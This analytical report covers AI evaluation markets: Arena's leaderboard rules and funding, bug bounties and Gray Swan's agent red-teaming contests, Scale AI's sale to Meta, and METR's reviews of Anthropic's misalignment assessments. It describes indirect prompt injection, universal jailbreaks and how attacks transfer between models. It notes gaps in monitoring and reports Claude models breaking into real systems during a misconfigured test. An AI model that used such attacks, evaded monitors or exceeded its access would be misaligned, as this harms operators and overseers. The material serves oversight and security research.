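Arena denied having a secret policy that favoured large companies. In March 2024 it had published rules for testing unreleased models, and it said that any developer could enter as many variants as the system could handle. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, told developers in its rules that they could test unreleased models anonymously and, on request, get a day's notice of a public model's rating. But Arena also promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the rules hadn't made this clear. The lack of university entries is what one would expect if mainly large developers knew about this option.

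The rules now mention multiple variants. If Arena tested a model before release, they also require it to label the model's score preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes help correct an inflated score. If 1,200 early votes put a score 20 points too high, adding 2,000 unbiased ones reduces the excess to about 7.5 points. Arena originally proposed requiring 2,000 new votes, and only for models tested alongside more than ten others. The current rule covers every model tested before release but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. The developer has usually had its launch publicity by the time Arena removes the label.

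Another rule deals with the kind of confusion Meta caused. A developer can have a model ranked up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in them, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

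Arena did not adopt the two strongest recommendations in "The Leaderboard Illusion", which were to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but Arena refuses to stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

### Selling tests to the companies it ranks

Arena became a company in April 2025, the month of the dispute, and investors valued it at $600 million a few weeks later.

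| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures |

The figures come from LMArena (2025), Wikipedia, Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The University of California, where the project began, is now a part-owner through UC Investments, which manages the university's money.

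Arena's income comes from AI Evaluations, a service for AI developers and other businesses. LMArena described it as in-depth analysis of how a model does with Arena's users, with samples of their feedback and guaranteed delivery times. Sacra explains that customers pay according to how many battles, votes and requests they use. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that sales were running at $100 million a year by June 2026, up from $30 million in December.

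OpenAI paid for one benchmark, but Arena has customers across the industry whose models it ranks, so it depends less on any one of them. Arena also earns more when developers test more variants, which means a strict limit on private testing would cost it money.

When it launched the service, Arena promised to rank all public models by the same method, regardless of any commercial interest. Outsiders can only partly check this, because Arena has published its ranking software but only some of its votes. It also reserves the right to adjust how often a model appears. Nothing suggests that a customer has ever bought a better place, and selling one would be foolish because Arena's value depends on people trusting its ranking.

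A TechCrunch podcast called the ranked companies Arena's "backers". None of the major AI developers is among the investors Arena has named, so the word probably refers to customers. However, some of Arena's investors have a financial interest in which company ranks first. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures in OpenAI.

### Lizzeri's model of a certifier

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, showed how a certifier with no competitors can profit by telling the public very little. In the paper's model, a seller knows how good its product is and buyers don't. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and the seller decides whether to pay for a test.

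Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay whatever quality they expect. They assume that a seller who avoids the test has a quality of 0, and offer it nothing. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a seller of quality 30 gains 30 from the test, so it will pay at most 30 to take it. The most profitable fee is 50, which only the better half of sellers will pay, so the certifier earns an average of 25 per seller.

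If the certifier instead publishes only that a seller took the test, every tested product looks average, and buyers offer 50 for it. All sellers will pay a fee of just under 50, so the certifier earns almost twice as much while buyers learn nothing about which products are good. The best sellers lose because they can't prove that they are better. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can bring back full disclosure.

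Arena is close to a monopoly in its niche. Yupp, which The Next Web called the only other start-up of its kind, closed in March 2026. But Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes a competing ranking by Scale AI, also based on user votes. Design Arena ranks models by votes on websites, images and other design work. A developer unhappy with its Arena ranking can also quote a different kind of test, such as ARC Prize's.

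Other assumptions in Lizzeri's model fit Arena badly. Arena lists public models for free and publishes their exact scores, so a developer doesn't look bad by refusing to pay. Lizzeri's seller already knows the quality of its product, whereas an AI developer can't be sure how thousands of strangers will vote and pays Arena largely to find out. Arena can therefore make money by telling developers a lot, without having to keep the public ignorant.

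The model is more useful for understanding private tests. Developers value being able to hide a poor result, and Arena lets them do so by publishing only the score of the version they release. If it published every private score, as Singh and colleagues wanted, developers would probably order fewer tests.

### Betting on the ranking

People can also make money by betting on Arena's scores in prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. Struct, a site that tracks these markets, lists one that paid out according to which company had the highest-rated model on Arena at noon, New York time, on 31 January 2026. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* counted about $1.95 million in trades on the November 2026 versions at two exchanges. In another market, people bet on whether the next Claude Mythos model on Arena would start with a score of at least 1,530.

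Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if a certain company is first in the ranking at the end of the month. Someone who has seen the private votes and knows that the company is about to release a much stronger model could buy 10,000 contracts for $4,000 and collect $10,000. The company's staff know about their model too, but only Arena's staff can also see what rival companies are testing. The profits would be modest, since a large order in a small market pushes up the price.

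Arena also has some influence over the outcome, because it decides when to list a new model. It does so once it considers the model's rating stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes but has no fixed date. Listing a model on 1 February instead of 31 January could change which company wins the January market, even if everyone at Arena acted honestly.

There is no publicly documented case of anyone trading on an unpublished Arena score. The known suspicions concern bets on other secrets, including the bets Drew reported on GPT-5.2's release date. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach, 2026) describes a suspected Google insider who won 22 of 23 bets on Polymarket and turned $3 million into $4.15 million in under a day. No American regulator had acted on that case by late February 2026.

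The rules on insider trading were unclear then. Polymarket's terms of service did not specifically mention it, according to Dubach, but Jay Clayton, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, said that fraud law applied to these markets and that people should expect prosecutions. Arena's published testing policy sets conditions for developers but, unlike METR's guidance for its staff, has none about bets by employees. Arena may well have such a rule in its employees' contracts, but people betting against them have no way of knowing whether it does.

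## Bug bounties and paid red-teaming

Developers pay people to make their models misbehave, which is a form of red-teaming. Some hire specialist firms, and some run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The developer learns where its model fails and who is good at making it fail. A firm that attacks several developers' models also learns which weaknesses the models share.

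### The terms of a bounty

In a typical deal, the developer gives a tester access to a model, sometimes with an unreleased safeguard. The tester tries to get past the safeguard, reports any attack that works, receives a payment and keeps the findings confidential. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for attacks on a safety system it had not yet deployed. It wanted "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards on many topics instead of just one. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for getting past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new filters, which were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model was already public, so these testers got early access only to the filters.

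OpenAI's current programme covers biology. In the April 2026 version, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, testers had to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward.

Anthropic's current programme covers hacking. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties for many clients, when they find them in Fable 5.

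| | OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Anthropic's Fable 5 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Applicants whom OpenAI selects | Security researchers |
| Reward | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, with smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion | No amount in the invitation |
| What testers may publish | Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in April covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications | No terms in the invitation |
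| Who owns the findings | Not mentioned in the announcement | Not mentioned in the invitation |

For OpenAI's testers, ownership hardly matters. Someone who owns an attack but can't show it to anybody has little use for it.

Keeping a prompt secret is sensible if it gets a model to help with biological weapons. But the April terms covered findings as well as prompts, so a tester who had watched GPT-5.5 answer all five questions could not have said so publicly. If OpenAI had been slow to fix the problem, outsiders would not have known. Software researchers can often publish after a fixed period, such as the 90 days DARPA's contest allowed. There is a good argument for being stricter with jailbreaks, because a software flaw is mostly harmless once everyone has installed the fix, while a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model.

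A developer that runs a private bounty can largely decide whom to tell about a weakness, unlike a manufacturer under China's 48-hour rule.

OpenAI also has a bounty that anyone can enter, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks but pays for ways to extract the company's secrets, including model answers that reveal proprietary information about reasoning. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* explains that OpenAI deals with certain kinds of harm in private campaigns, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The findings that would worry the public most therefore tend to be kept the most secret.

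A developer also learns from a bounty who its best attackers are. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and it invites people from a vetted list of trusted biological red-teamers. After a few rounds it will know which of them can get dangerous answers out of a model. That information is useful for hiring, and a hostile government would probably want it too.

HackerOne, the outside company that runs the bounty, may also learn a good deal. Besides the jailbreak programme, it hosts the bug bounty that has taken all reports of security flaws in Anthropic's systems since May 2026, according to HackerOne (2026). Reports of both kinds of weakness therefore arrive on its servers.

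### The Gray Swan contest of 2025

Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon, runs public contests in which anyone can attack AI models for prizes. Its contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025 was the largest of its kind at the time. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor and judge, its American counterpart helped with the judging, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added to the prize money.

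The targets were AI agents, models that can act through tools such as a database or an online shop. Entrants tried to make them break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The tools and records were simulated. Entrants faced 44 such scenarios and 22 models, and the models all had code names.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, counted almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

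The models still differed a lot. Gray Swan (2025) reported success rates from 1.47% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 6.49% against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. If each attempt had succeeded independently at those rates, an attacker would have needed about 47 attempts for an even chance of beating the Claude model and about 10 for the Llama model. The Claude model would slow down someone typing attempts by hand but wouldn't do much to stop someone who could automate them.

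The sponsors paid $171,800 in prizes, less than $3 per successful attack, and only 161 people won any money.

### How far the attacks carried over

Gray Swan selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. On a single attempt, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. After ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest, so whoever holds such a collection has a head start against models that nobody has attacked yet.

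Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Attacks that worked on the stronger models usually worked on the weaker ones too. One attack that entrants could reuse with small changes worked in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% of them on models from Cohere and Meta.

A follow-up contest in late 2025 measured this more precisely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. As in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, the attacks were instructions planted in material the agent would read, but entrants usually also had to keep the agent from revealing the attack in its answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

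The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models:

| Attacks that had first beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% against Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% against weaker models |

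Each of the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 had roughly an even chance or better of working on any other model in the contest, so they were far more valuable than one would expect from their number.

Real attackers would probably succeed less often than these entrants, who could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn with the agent.

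### Who received the attacks

After the first contest, the sponsoring developers got the full set of attacks. Taken literally, this means OpenAI and Anthropic each received working attacks on the other's models. The public got a paper with success rates and some examples. Gray Swan said it would keep the benchmark it built from the attacks as a private leaderboard, so that developers couldn't train for it and criminals couldn't copy it.

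The rules were tighter in late 2025. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and American institutes received everything. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that CAISI, the American institute, will use the data to improve its own tests. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, none of which had worked on any closed model.

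The newer rule is meant to keep each developer's weaknesses private, but it can't fully do so when their models share weaknesses, and it doesn't protect all developers equally. Anthropic's own data includes the 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5, which also work on its competitors' models about half the time or more. Qwen's developer would learn almost nothing about how to attack Opus from the attacks on Qwen. The company with the most robust model therefore gets the attacks most useful against everyone else's. There is no sign that Anthropic has used its data to attack competitors' models, and its staff would have to break a competitor's terms of service to do so.

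Gray Swan also withheld the names of seven of the first contest's 22 models from the public at their developers' request. The published ranking named models from six companies, and the later paper listed eight participating companies. Readers could therefore work out that the ranking hadn't named Google's and Amazon's models, but not which score belonged to which company.

Some of the models were unreleased. Entrants made almost 14,000 attempts on OpenAI's o3 before its public release later in April, knowing it only by the code name Draco. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, they could be disqualified for trying to identify a model. Attacks on o3 succeeded 2.5% of the time, but the paper notes that this rate may be too high because o3 was added late, when entrants already had attacks that worked on other models.

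Entrants could publish their own attacks 30 days after the first contest ended, which is much more generous than OpenAI's terms. In return, the platform's general terms give Gray Swan "and its partners" a permanent worldwide licence to use and share entrants' attacks for any purpose.

### What a shared contractor learns

Gray Swan now tests models for several competing developers. Its *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its security platform, and its *Test Safety at Scale* advertises tests before launch by a network of more than 23,000 people. Gray Swan also advertises that a customer's model will face attacks nobody has published yet. Andy Zou of Gray Swan said in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that the company's contests include unreleased models.

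The contests have become regular. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, in early 2026, and in April, June, July and August. In October Gray Swan announced another with $300,000 in prizes. Because Gray Swan repeats the contests, it can see which developers are getting better at stopping attacks and which weaknesses persist from one model to the next. A developer sees this history mainly for its own models.

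Gray Swan could use this knowledge selfishly by telling a customer how to embarrass a rival. A more likely temptation is to use the contests to benefit Cygnal, a filter it sells to protect AI systems from attacks. More frightening contest results make the filter easier to sell, and the attacks would be excellent material for improving it. Gray Swan told entrants in the spring 2025 contest that it doesn't train its defences on their attacks, but the general licence would allow it to, so entrants depend on that promise.

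The testing company's investors include Hudson River Trading, a firm that trades shares and other assets very quickly. Early knowledge of a model's flaws could be valuable to a trader, particularly now that Anthropic's shares are on the stock market. An investor in a testing company doesn't normally see its customers' test results, and there is no evidence that this one does, but a developer would obviously want to check before handing over an unreleased model.

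Gray Swan also knows who the best attackers are. Five people tied for first place in the spring 2025 contest with 924 successes each, counting at most one per scenario and model. Since 924 is 44 × 21, they had probably beaten every scenario on every model that counted, and Gray Swan had to rank them by speed. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attacks that worked across scenarios and models with only small changes. Four of the families each came from a single person, and the broadest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

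A developer would learn more from talking to those four people than from reading thousands of ordinary attempts. The organisers used this knowledge to offer the ten best entrants in spring 2025 fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan now promises entrants to its weekly contest, *Proving Ground*, a public record that will help them get hired for well-paid security work. This helps the attackers, who can show the record to any employer, but Gray Swan still sees all the attempts behind it.

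### Scale AI and the sale to Meta

In June 2025, Scale AI, a contractor that had promised to keep its customers' secrets, sold half of itself to one of their rivals. The company, founded in 2016, paid large numbers of people to write and label training data, and its customers included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. It also ranked AI models and built tests for them, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions created with the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

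In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale said that developers could take the tests voluntarily and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale could therefore have learned about a poor result that a developer kept from the government. It isn't clear whether any developer used the arrangement.

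Four months later Meta bought 49% of Scale AI. The price was $14.3 billion in most reports and around $15 billion in Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), which adds that the shares had no voting rights. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work and took a few employees with him.

*Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana, says that developers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products so that its workers could label the right things. Someone who knows what examples a company is paying for, and how many, can guess fairly well what its next model will be able to do. A large order for expert-written chemistry problems, for instance, suggests that the company wants its model to get better at chemistry. Five sources told Reuters that Meta's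 rivals feared Meta could learn their research priorities and plans this way.

The evidence that customers left because of the deal varies:

| Customer | What it reportedly did | How strong the link to Meta is |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned to end all its key contracts, worth about $200 million in 2025 | Strong, although it had been looking for other suppliers for over a year |
| OpenAI | Confirmed that it was phasing out Scale | Weak, because it said the decision came before the deal |
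| Microsoft | Was backing away | Based on unnamed sources |
| xAI | Was looking to leave | Based on one unnamed source |

Google mattered most because it had spent about $150 million at Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue that year. OpenAI's finance chief said just after the deal that the company would keep working with Scale. But within days, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had already been winding down the work because it needed more specialised data. Scale's competitors told Reuters that neutrality had become essential, but they were also hoping to win its customers.

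In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), Scale promised to keep each customer's data separate and to give Meta no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information. Wang would stay on the board but take no part in daily operations, and company rules required directors to recuse themselves from matters where they had a conflict of interest. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, said in Bloomberg Tax's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had no "preferential access" to anything.

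These safeguards are reasonable for information that reached Scale after the deal, but they do much less about what Wang and his colleagues already knew. Wang had run the company for years and may well have known what each big customer was buying, and stepping out of later board meetings doesn't remove that knowledge. He still had a duty to protect Scale's confidential information, and no public evidence shows that he broke it. But at Meta he would have to make decisions about the same kinds of research without using any of that information.

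Meta's lack of votes also protects Scale's customers less than it appears to. Meta couldn't use its shares to order Scale's managers to hand over a file, but it owned almost half of the company and planned to buy more of its services. The managers had just lost Google's business, so they had good reason to keep Meta happy.

Scale continued to work for governments. In September 2025 Droege described a growing focus on them in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), and in October Scale AI (2025) announced an agreement with South Korea's AI safety institute. A government has less to fear from Meta than Google does, because it doesn't compete with Meta. But a developer that does compete with Meta might hesitate to let a government test its model through Scale, because Meta owns 49% of Scale.

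### How outsiders reportedly reached Mythos

Developers that left Scale still depended on contractors. Metz reported that OpenAI was relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which finds experts to help train models. Hackers later stole information from Mercor, and a group of outsiders reportedly used some of it to help find Anthropic's most closely guarded model.

Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that the group had been using Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks. According to The Next Web, its members collected information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel. The group gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

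According to Fortune's (2026) summary, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access, and the group then used what the Mercor leak had revealed about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the company had put the model. Bloomberg's sources said the group hadn't used Mythos for hacking.

Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It told AFP that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that there was no evidence so far that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that vendor (Citizen Digital, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). Anthropic did not confirm whether anyone had got in, how, or what they had used the model for. It also did not name the vendor or describe its work, so the vendor may not have been a testing firm.

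The group very probably did gain access, since it gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its claim to have done nothing harmful is harder to check, because its members had an obvious reason to say so.

Each of the roughly 40 organisations with permission to use Mythos, and each contractor, adds people whose accounts someone could misuse. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of the 40 did would be about one in three.

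Testing firms are especially attractive targets because they often hold models with the safeguards switched off. Their mistakes can also let a model reach systems outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a single outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet.

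The Discord group seems to have mainly wanted to try the newest model, and it was willing to show a reporter what it found. A spy who got in the same way would have kept quiet, so the known cases probably understate how often outsiders reach unreleased models.

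## METR, a non-profit reviewer inside the laboratories

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examines models from many of the same companies as Gray Swan and Scale AI do, but takes no money from those companies. Since October 2026, six of its staff have also worked inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. METR split from its parent, the Alignment Research Center, in December 2023 to become a separate non-profit.

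METR began by measuring what AI agents could do, and now also reviews the reports in which developers argue that their models are safe enough. When a review relies on confidential evidence, it is much harder to check than a test score, which other testers can try to reproduce.

### Who pays for METR's work

METR relies mainly on donations. According to its *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The donors it names include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

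METR also no longer allows donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had written on the Effective Altruism Forum (as elizabethbarnes) that METR was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives.

METR still gets free computing from laboratories, another item on her list, and uses it for its own research as well as evaluations. With $71 million, METR could probably afford to pay for its use of the public models.

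METR promises to reduce its staff's conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds the condition that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

### Keeping the laboratories' secrets

METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. These rules limit how many people can compare rival developers, though somebody at METR has to see information from more than one project to write a report on four companies.

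METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident revealed anything sensitive, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

### What a developer can remove from a report

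METR negotiates its publication terms with each developer, and they have varied a lot:

| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, February to March | Nothing to block the industry-wide report | Unless the report notes otherwise, no redaction mattered to the conclusions |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Block conclusions that relied on non-public information | OpenAI's review changed no conclusions |
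| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Redact non-public information, but not hide that it had done so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic didn't use its power over the October review, when that power was greatest, but used it heavily in November, probably because METR had seen much more by then. A company risks little by letting a reviewer write freely about one document, but it risks much more if the reviewer has been through its internal data.

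On 15 October Anthropic announced the "employee-like" arrangement that gives METR deeper access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that the company can't veto what METR publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both are right, but the possible redactions matter more to a reader who wants to check METR's reasoning.

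Even modest redactions can remove what a sceptic would want to see. METR cut details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report it had given OpenAI from its 2025 report on GPT-5, according to its employee Lucas Sato. He said none of this had affected the conclusions, which may be true, but another researcher might have read the extracts differently.

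### The October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the previous rating, in February, had been "very low".

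Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. If something did go wrong, it thinks its safeguards would probably limit the damage.

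In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR using only the internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. For its March review of a similar report on sabotage, METR (2026) had also used its own measurements of the model and other non-public evidence.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They gave some credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, but relied much more on the models' limited capabilities, a reason that gets weaker with every more capable model. The review appeared 97 days after the date it described, by which time Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

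Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The second admission makes their agreement much weaker evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader is 80% sure the risk is low, and that METR would accept a "low" rating 90% of the time when it was correct. If METR would also accept 60% of incorrect "low" ratings, its agreement should make the reader only about 86% sure. If it would accept just 10% of them, the reader could be 97% sure. METR's doubt about its methods puts its review closer to the first case.

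Some examples appeared only in the internal version of the report. They led METR to think that Anthropic's systems for monitoring what its models do were weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public report would therefore have thought too well of the monitoring. METR's readers know to think less of it, but not how much less, because they can't tell whether the omitted examples were small slips or serious failures. The omissions don't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It gave METR the unflattering examples and let METR say publicly that they were unflattering. It also had a possible reason to leave them out, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help somebody get past it. Still, without the review, nobody outside the company would have known that the omissions made it look better.

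METR's agreement also covers only part of the August report. Its published reviews deal with two sections, and neither is the one on chemical and biological weapons. In that section, Anthropic revealed that its filters had been off for 133 million chats with contractors, which The Next Web thought was the most serious disclosure in the report.

### When most of the evidence stays private

The second of those reviews came out on 5 November and covered a section on AI that could take over the work of developing AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

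METR based that judgement on a wider investigation, which it published the same day as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from this work. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason, and not only for Anthropic. If the evidence showed which uses of AI speed up research the most, publishing it would let every competitor learn them, and the whole industry might move faster. But withholding it also means a few people at METR know things about Anthropic's progress that its rivals would want to know.

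Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. A trustworthy reviewer can summarise clear evidence with little loss, but secrecy does more harm when the evidence is ambiguous, because readers need to know which interpretation the reviewer chose and what the others were.

Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, had made a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She warned against building safety standards on opaque judgement. She also argued that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

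A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because readers know roughly what auditors check and what counts as a failure, but METR's readers have no such rules. So Cotra's argument applies to METR's reports too, although Anthropic chose the redactions.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A reviewer also depends on what the company's staff feel free to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

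The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about which documents to send or which channel to use, and a company can enforce such a rule strictly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders don't have enough information to say which happened, or whether the same explanation fits all three people.

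The dispute shows how easily the limits can be unclear. A non-disclosure agreement covers what METR does with the information it receives, but it doesn't necessarily establish whether an OpenAI researcher should answer an unexpected follow-up question or volunteer a worry that METR hasn't asked about. Volunteering worries matters more, because an outsider often doesn't know what to ask. A researcher who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may well decide to answer only the listed questions.

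A company could reduce the problem by telling its staff in writing what they may discuss with an evaluator and through which channels, and by promising not to punish honest answers within those limits. Access like METR's at Anthropic also helps, because evaluators who can use the company's internal tools can look some things up without an employee deciding what to send.

METR's work with OpenAI evidently continued despite the dispute. Thirteen days after the announcement, METR published a review of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents, based on three weeks of work by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research.

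### Does repeated access make METR dependent?

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. A reviewer who returns that often learns where to look, but also gets to know the people and has more to lose if the company stops inviting it back.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

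The complaint about authority is the most convincing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't ask them to leave. METR has only its agreement with Anthropic and the company's public promises. Breaking those promises would be embarrassing, particularly since Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, but that is a much weaker constraint than the risk of losing a banking licence.

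METR's defenders can point out that no developer can cut its budget and that it could survive losing one, because it works with several. Its donors and readers also presumably value it for being hard to influence. But independent funding can't replace access to unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute lost some of its access despite having a government budget.

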